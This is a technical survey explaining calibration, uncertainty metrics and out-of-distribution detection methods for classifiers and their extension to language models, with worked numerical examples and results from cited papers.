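# From out-of-distribution detection and calibration to language-model uncertainty

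## What do calibration, anomaly detection and uncertainty mean?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how far to trust a model's individual outputs. It includes calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. It overlaps with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the model's training data. From about 2016, researchers worked on these problems mostly with classifiers, programs that sort images or texts into a fixed set of classes. After 2022, much of the work moved to language models, which generate text. Researchers kept the same terms, although some of them fit free text badly.

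### How a model produces a probability

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). Training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. An image enters as a grid of numbers, and each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These intermediate values are the hidden activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

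$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

The results are all positive and add up to one. The largest of them usually serves as the classifier's confidence.

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "cat" gets 7.39/11.11, or 67%. If the cat logit were 4 instead of 2, "cat" would get 94%. The exponential turns modest differences between scores into large differences between probabilities. The sum includes only the listed classes, so the probabilities for cat, dog and horse add up to 100% even when the photograph shows a teapot.

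A language model applies the same function to a much longer list. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step the softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

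If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, its probability is their product, about 0.68. Each further token can only lower the product, so long answers look uncertain just because they are long. To correct for this, researchers often take the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this correction works in practice but has little theoretical justification, because it in effect assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length.

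Developers train language models in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant using supervised examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Post-training also changes the token probabilities, so we can't infer how the assistant behaves from measurements of the pretrained model alone.

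### Silent failure and the safety motivation

Safety researchers took up these problems because a classifier can be confidently wrong on data unlike its training set. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) considered a system that learns from one distribution, $p_0$, and is then used on another, $p^*$. They expected its performance to drop, but worried more that it would carry on as if it were performing well. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes confident mistakes on noisy ones, as some of the researchers had seen themselves. A medical classifier can be so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no doctor reviews the case. An autonomous agent might overload a power grid because it confidently misjudges a region to be short of electricity. The researchers wanted a system to perform well on $p^*$ often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that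 it can act cautiously or ask a human. Uncertainty estimation tries to meet the second requirement.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which makes the output rarely close to an even spread over the classes, even when the input is nothing like a digit.

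Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) classed both lines of work as monitoring. An anomaly detector can warn the operators of a hazardous system and flag new kinds of misuse, but it must raise few false alarms, or people will start to ignore it. Calibrated probabilities help a human supervisor decide when to trust the system and when to override it. Such concerns are common in AI safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, found that the largest group of papers dealt with risks from noise and outliers.

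The terms for unfamiliar inputs are a muddle. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the interest in anomalies back to a definition from 1969, on which an outlier is a sample that deviates markedly from the rest. That leaves open how much is "markedly" and what to measure the deviation in, since two images can be close in their pixels and far apart in a network's hidden activations. Several research communities then set up the task differently:

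- In novelty detection, all the training data count as one normal class.
- In open-set recognition, the researcher withholds some classes of a dataset from training, and the model must sort the remaining classes while spotting members of the missing ones.
- In OOD detection, the unfamiliar test inputs typically come from another dataset altogether.
- Anomaly detection, in the narrow sense, allows for a few abnormal samples in the training data themselves.

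Salehi and colleagues add that researchers use the names interchangeably all the same.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are correct. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, with prediction $\hat Y$, truth $Y$ and confidence $\hat P$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

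This is a property of a group of answers. No single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated, because it is simply right or wrong.

To estimate the gap from a finite test, one sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and compares the share of correct answers in each bin, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, with the average confidence there, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

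$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect, though the value depends on how one cuts the bins, among other weaknesses.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC is also used for OOD detection, with familiar and unfamiliar inputs in place of correct and wrong answers.

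The Brier score combines the two virtues. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. If an answer is right with probability $q$, the expected score for stating $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$, so a forecaster cannot improve the expected score by overstating or understating the probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

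Suppose two systems each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. System A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 90% to each right answer and 60% to each wrong one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 70 right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.115 |

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so its ECE is zero. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. B's answers fall into two bins, one with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 1, the other with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0. Its ECE is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25$, which is very high. Yet every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one,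 so B's AUROC is 1, and its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3 \times 0.6^2 = 0.115$, about half of A's.

A system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a confidence score is useful. B is also easier to repair. Someone who checks a batch of its answers will notice that those scored 90% are always right and those scored 60% are always wrong, and can relabel the two scores as 100% and 0%. B is then perfect on every measure, as long as new questions resemble the old ones. Relabelling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all get the same score.

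Both patterns occur in real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions and compared the confidence the model stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had a better (lower) ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but a worse (higher) Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147.

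They explain the reversal with a decomposition from weather forecasting, which splits the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus a constant set by the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how much accuracy in the separate confidence groups varies around the overall accuracy, and stated confidence had only half as much resolution. Only 28% of the answers were correct, and after recalibration the stated confidence mostly stayed near that figure, much as system A stays at 70%. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest systems. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite in newer open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had a high ECE.

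Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) considers AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives priority to discrimination. In the studies it reviews, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. Cutting the model's error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

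Much of this disagreement is about how confidence scores will be used. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer marked "80%" needs about 80% of such answers to be correct, while a program that withholds the lowest-scoring tenth of its answers only needs the scores to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. Neither calibration nor ranking quality establishes whether a model has anything that should be called self-knowledge.

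### Two kinds of uncertainty

A confidence of 50% can have different causes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who doesn't know Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the question itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and further information can reduce it. The distinction may not matter to a system that must always answer, but it matters when the system can do something else, such as look the answer up or ask the user what an ambiguous question meant.

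The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds relies on entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, a measure of spread that is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 bit for an even choice between two. Take several models that all fit the training data, and average their predictions:

$$\underbrace{H[\text{average prediction}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average } H[\text{each prediction}]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

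If two models both give even odds on a coin flip, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one model gives heads a probability of 1 and the other gives tails a probability of 1, the average is still even odds and the total is 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the whole bit is epistemic.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than the formula implies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one measured feature but can be separated perfectly with a second, so which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on which measurements one may add. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and call the common usage incoherent, because researchers use each word for several different quantities. For example, the "aleatoric" term in the formula is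 only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be far off. The two words still help when one asks what would make a model less uncertain, but a reported figure for either kind warrants more suspicion.

### What changes when the output is text

Measuring calibration requires only a confidence score for each answer and whether the answer was right. Multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding tests already record which answers are right, and some confidence score is usually available. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Calibration is harder to measure for free text, because both confidence and correctness are hard to define.

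A classifier chooses from a list of mutually exclusive options. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{47}$ different strings of ten tokens, and many of them mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem by asking for the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, which suggests serious doubt, but the two correct answers have a combined probability of 0.9. Token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. Generated text is also harder to judge as right or wrong, because one sentence in a paragraph can be right and the next wrong.

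The boundary of the training distribution is also harder to draw for language models. A photograph of a cat is clearly outside the distribution for a network trained on handwritten digits, but language models' training corpora are so large that it is difficult to define what they leave out (*Safeguarding Large Language Models*, 2024). To get a clear case, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained from scratch, character by character, on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then added typos to the test stories.

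*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts changes in goals and in the form of the interaction as part of the shift a language model faces, so unfamiliar wording may not be the main concern. A request written entirely in ordinary sentences can still come with a new tool or safety policy that nothing in training prepared the model for.

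## How did classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest detector, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, scores each input by the classifier's largest softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, and treats inputs with low scores as unfamiliar. Every classifier already computes this probability, so the detector needs no extra training or second network. It looks unpromising, though, because their digit classifier was 91% confident, on average, about random noise.

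Softmax probabilities are badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, but they still separate them well from familiar ones. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs, trucks and horses, had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes. That is far too high for images that mostly belong to none of the ten classes. But its confidence on CIFAR-10 test photographs was usually higher still, and the AUROC was 95%. Even the digit classifier separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

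The same score also separated the network's correct CIFAR-10 answers from its mistakes, with an AUROC of 93%. An operator therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the photograph shows an unfamiliar object or a blurry view of a familiar one, such as a cat.

The baseline did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. With a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects, its AUROC against five held-out subjects was 75%. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, its AUROC was 80% against tweets but only 61% against weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style. The tagger's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

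### Better scores from the same network

Later researchers looked for scores that use more of what a trained classifier computes. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the largest softmax probability but changes two things first. It divides the logits $z_i(x)$ by a large temperature $T$, typically 1,000, and it nudges every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the network's confidence:

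$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{\exp(z_i(x)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x)/T)}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\bigr)$$

The detector then uses $S(\tilde{x};T)$ as its score.

At a temperature of 1,000, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 33.37% instead of 67%. The small excess over one third reflects $U_1$, the average gap between the top logit and the others. Liang and colleagues show that for large $T$ the score depends on the gaps through $U_1 - U_2/(2T)$, where $U_2$ is the average squared gap. Familiar images tend to have a larger $U_1$, which helps detection. But their gaps also tend to be more uneven, so for the same $U_1$ they have a larger $U_2$, which makes detection harder. A photograph of a dog, for example, produces a fairly high "cat" logit and a very low "truck" logit. Raising $T$ shrinks the $U_2$ term, which interferes with detection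 at ordinary temperatures. The nudge helps because the network's confidence is more sensitive to small pixel changes on familiar images, so the same $\varepsilon$ raises their scores more.

The miss rate is the percentage of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on outliers cropped from Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. For a different network architecture tested on the same data, ODIN cut it from 38.9% to 23.4%.

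Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 held-out images from each outlier dataset, which a deployed system might not have. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that the method therefore has as many settings of $\varepsilon$ as the benchmark has outlier datasets, though Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant. ODIN barely helped when they trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and used the other 20 as outliers. The miss rate fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. ODIN also uses much more extreme temperatures than calibration does, and all its scores lie close to one divided by the number of classes. Salehi and colleagues note that such a score may no longer mean anything as a confidence.

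The Mahalanobis score ignores the softmax and looks at the hidden activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the average activation vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how the activations vary around these averages. A new input with activations $f(x)$ gets the score

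$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

This score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class, measured in units of normal variation. Suppose one activation usually varies by 10 and another, independent of it, by 1. A deviation of 5 then adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it occurs in the first activation and 25 if it occurs in the second.

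The formula fits if the classes form Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds that all have the same shape. Lee and colleagues argue that such clouds would lead to a softmax classifier, so a trained softmax classifier might have them. This argument isn't conclusive, because other arrangements also lead to a softmax. But they also found that assigning images to the nearest class average was about as accurate as using the softmax.

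Much of the Mahalanobis method's success came from additions to its basic score. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, as outliers, the softmax baseline caught 32.5% of outliers while accepting 95% of familiar images. ODIN caught 86.6%, and the plain Mahalanobis score on the last hidden layer caught 54.5%. Adding a small ODIN-style change to the pixels raised the Mahalanobis result to 92.3%, and using both this change and a weighted sum of scores from all layers raised it to 96.4%. The low-level layers often separated outliers better than the last one.

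The energy score returns to the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(z_i(x))$$

and flagged inputs with high energy, i.e. with small logits overall. The softmax discards this information. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the negative energies are 2.4 and 12.4. In symbols, $\log \max_k p_k = E(x) + \max_i z_i(x)$. On familiar images the first term tends to be lower and the second higher, so the two partly cancel. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number on which one network had confidences of 1.00 and 0.99. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

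They also go too far in describing energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs, meaning how common such inputs are in the training distribution. The usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all the logits for one image changes its energy but not the loss. The loss therefore doesn't force energy to track density, and how well it does so has to be measured.

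Liu and colleagues compared the scores on one architecture, averaging over six outlier datasets:

| Score | CIFAR-10: miss rate | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: miss rate | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.1% | 93.3% | 54.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

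No score was best in every setting, and with 100 classes even the best one missed more than half of the outliers. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector catches most outliers. The detector in the first row missed half of them despite an AUROC of 90.9%. Energy needs no tuning, and it was still a standard starting point in *TriScore* (2026). That paper first subtracts each class's average logit to correct for some classes getting larger logits than others regardless of the image.

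### Why generative models failed at the same task

All of these scores come from a network trained to tell classes apart. Modeling the inputs themselves seems more direct. The kind of generative image model used here assigns a probability density to every possible image, and training raises the density of the training images. One could then flag any low-density image as unfamiliar, an idea that goes back at least to 1994.

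Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail completely. They trained Glow, a generative model whose densities can be computed exactly, on CIFAR-10 photographs. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.389. An image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the average house number was more likely under the model by about 3,300 bits, a factor of $2^{3300}$. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, as did a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood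 to CIFAR-10 images.

Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less. A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 shows the effect. Data drawn from this curve have an average log density of −1.42. Data with the same mean and half the standard deviation average −1.04 because they stay nearer the peak. The theory predicts that greying an image, which moves its pixel values towards the middle, will raise its likelihood, and it did. However, the derivation is only approximate, and the version for this pair of datasets covers a restricted form of Glow.

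Other work emphasizes complexity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images always get the highest likelihoods and complex ones tend to get the lowest, and it builds a competitive detector by accounting for complexity. A related remedy, the likelihood ratio, divides out a "background" likelihood, which *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) explains is the model's general bias towards simple images. The variance and complexity explanations overlap, since a flat grey image has little of either.

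A third explanation is that an image can have a very high density under the model but lie in a region that the model almost never generates, because a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density. In a standard bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions, for example, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, where there is far more volume. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) uses this distinction to build a detector that accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the region around it holds a non-negligible share of the probability. To assess that share, the detector estimates the number of independent directions in which the model's images vary in that region.

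*Resultant* (2024) calls the cause unresolved. It points out that complexity can't be the explanation when the two datasets are about equally complex, and it lists other possible causes, such as models learning local pixel correlations instead of what the picture shows. It is clearer that a raw likelihood is not a safe measure of familiarity.

### Outlier exposure

Apart from some tuning, the methods so far use only familiar data to detect unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead trained the network on irrelevant data. The procedure has four steps.

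1. Train a classifier on its task in the usual way, for example on CIFAR-10.
2. Collect a large and varied auxiliary set of images that don't belong to the task. For CIFAR-10 they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web.
3. Train the classifier a little further, for ten passes through the CIFAR-10 data, with an added loss on the auxiliary images.
4. Test it on outliers from other datasets, using the largest softmax probability as the score, exactly as in the baseline.

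The loss in the third step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

The first term gets smaller as the classifier gives the right class a higher probability on familiar images. The second is smallest when the prediction on an auxiliary image is spread evenly over all $K$ classes. With three classes, the second term is 1.10 for an even spread and 2.40 for a prediction of 94%, 5% and 2% (from logits of 4, 1 and 0). The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

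The test is only meaningful if the auxiliary set and the test outliers are separate. CIFAR-100 was one of the test sets, and 80 Million Tiny Images includes the CIFAR photographs, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed them. They chose $\lambda$ using other, artificial outliers, such as photographs with inverted colours or shuffled patches, rather than retuning for each test set as ODIN does. Even without shared images, the auxiliary set is so broad that it probably contains some landscapes and textures, which were also among the test outliers.

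They reported a false-alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch a fixed share of outliers. Papers use "FPR95" for both this rate and the miss rate above, so the figures aren't interchangeable. For CIFAR-10 at 95% detection, the average false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, while classification error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. For text, they used sentences from Wikipedia as auxiliary data. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts in 20 subjects, false alarms at 90% detection fell from 42.4% to 4.9%. The text classifiers were small recurrent networks, much less capable than the pretrained text models that researchers later used as detectors.

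Outlier exposure also partly fixed the likelihood failure. Hendrycks and colleagues took PixelCNN++, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, and added a penalty for failing to assign auxiliary images sufficiently lower likelihoods than training images. The AUROC against house numbers rose from 15.8%, far worse than guessing, to 75.8%. With the threshold set to detect 95% of unfamiliar images, the model still wrongly flagged 86.9% of familiar ones.

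### Does exposure to some outliers generalise to others?

Outlier exposure assumes that a network that has learned to give low-confidence predictions on one set of irrelevant inputs will do the same on others. Liu and colleagues' version of outlier exposure trains the energy to be low on familiar images and high on auxiliary ones. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution for this version is equivalent to a two-way classifier that separates training images from auxiliary images. Such a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly and still have no guaranteed behaviour on an image that resembles neither, which is a theoretical reason to be cautious about the assumption.

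The auxiliary data need not resemble the test outliers, at least when the familiar data are as narrow as images of ten digits. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier to treat ordinary photographs as unfamiliar, then tested it on icons and emojis. The false-alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For photographed letters and other characters, which look much more like house numbers, it fell from 6.4% to 0.1%.

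The auxiliary data have to be varied and realistic. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the classifier quickly learned to spot the noise but got no better at detecting other outliers. Images from a generator trained alongside the classifier helped much less than real ones. Variety mattered more than volume. Using 50,000 auxiliary images worked almost as well as using the full collection, but CIFAR-10, with only ten classes, was nearly useless as the auxiliary set for a CIFAR-100 classifier. With text, they had to process the auxiliary sentences to look more like the training text, because otherwise the network could reduce the loss by learning a superficial difference between the two.

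The clearest failures involve subtle anomalies. A classifier trained on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 types of scene, and exposed to a broad set of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had to flag pictures of 69 other types of scene. Exposure changed its false alarm rate from 87.3% to 87.5%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the rate went from 64.9% to 62.1%. These two datasets share no classes, but their classes are similar. For example, CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has trucks.

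Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when the familiar data are very diverse, though the number of classes alone doesn't determine the difficulty. The average false-alarm rate after exposure was 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and 38.5% for CIFAR-100, which suggests that fewer images look unfamiliar when the familiar ones are more varied. Yet the average for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, fell from 66.3% to 14.0%. On photographs from 800 other ImageNet classes, which are subtle outliers, the rate fell from 67.3% to 11.6%.

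The difference probably comes from the auxiliary data. The Tiny ImageNet classifier trained against thousands of other ImageNet classes, which are related to its own classes in much the same way as the 800 test classes are. The scene classifier trained against the same collection, which is organised mainly around objects, so it probably saw few unfamiliar scenes that closely resembled the ones it knew. If so, exposure can teach a network to notice subtle anomalies, but only when the auxiliary set contains equally subtle ones, and whoever chooses that set has to know in advance roughly what they would look like. Researchers who later trained language models on unanswerable questions had to make a similar choice of examples. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers extra weight in training, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on plain noise.

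## What became of out-of-distribution detection when generative models arrived?

It is hard to define what a language model's huge training corpus leaves out. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, therefore define familiar inputs by the dataset of the application and disregard what was in the pretraining text. Other detectors for text do much the same. An input is then unfamiliar only relative to a reference set that somebody has chosen, and the word can mean at least five things:

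- The topic or style is new, as when a system built to summarise BBC articles receives a chat transcript.
- The task is new. Someone might ask the same system to translate an article, in perfectly ordinary news English.
- The answer depends on events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. "Who won the election?" looks the same before and after the vote.
- The input is hostile or harmful, such as a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) or a plain request for help with a crime.
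- The request is outside a product's scope. A bank's assistant may be able to write a good poem, but the bank doesn't want it to.

Comparing an input with reference texts works well for detecting new topics and styles, but it can't detect that a fact has changed, which requires a date or a search. A product's scope depends on the operator's policy rather than the model's ability. Researchers sometimes merge these meanings of "out-of-distribution". *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter that counts adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries as out-of-distribution.

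### Pretraining made the old benchmarks easy

Older detectors did worst when the outliers resembled the training classes. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the best AUROC was still about 85% in 2021. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used a Vision Transformer, an image network with the same basic architecture as language models. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger photograph collection, and they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis distance in its hidden activations gave an AUROC of 96%, about the same as the researchers got when they sorted the images by eye. With one example image from each outlier class, the AUROC rose to 98.7%.

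ImageNet-21k has plenty of cats, dogs and trucks, so the network had probably learned to recognise most of the CIFAR-10 classes, the outliers in this test, before it saw CIFAR-100. Architecture mattered too, since two networks of an older type with the same pretraining reached only 82% and 90%. On a genomics benchmark, pretraining raised the AUROC from 66% to only 77%. The improved image detector was also easy to fool. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports that a small change to the pixels of one CIFAR-10 image cut its outlier score from about 2,800, typical of outliers, to about 600, well within the range of familiar images.

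For text, Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, without fine-tuning it. They measured how far a new text's embedding (the vector of activations that represents it) lay from those of familiar texts. With forum posts from 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, and a threshold that accepted 95% of those posts, the detector missed no outliers from six of seven other datasets and under 2% from the seventh. On one of the six, the best fine-tuned model missed 24.8%. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model places each kind of text in its own cluster, while fine-tuning splits the familiar cluster into one per class, and unfamiliar texts end up in the gaps.

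Forum posts differ from film reviews or image captions in length and format as well as in subject, so they may have been easy to tell apart. When the familiar and unfamiliar texts came from one news dataset and differed only in category, the pretrained model's AUROC fell to 0.816 with a nearest-neighbour distance and 0.550 with the Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuned models did better, with 0.925 and 0.877 respectively. The "near perfect" detection in the paper's title applies only to a change of domain.

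Out-of-distribution detection remained far from solved on harder image benchmarks. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) calls its method competitive on ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 38.6% for distant outliers and 48.8% for outliers similar to the in-distribution data.

### Scoring generated text by distance

A system that writes text raises a further question, because its output can also look unusual. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied models that summarise or translate. Such a model has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Their detector for summaries works as follows:

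1. Run 10,000 articles from the training set through the encoder and average the final-layer activations over the tokens of each article. This gives one embedding per article.
2. Fit a Gaussian to these embeddings, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Fit a second, "background" Gaussian, with $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$, to the embeddings of 10,000 general web pages.
3. Repeat this for outputs, using the decoder's activations. The first Gaussian now comes from the human-written summaries in the training set and the background one from summaries that the model itself writes for the web pages.
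4. Score the embedding $z$ of a new input or output by the relative Mahalanobis distance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) \;-\; (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

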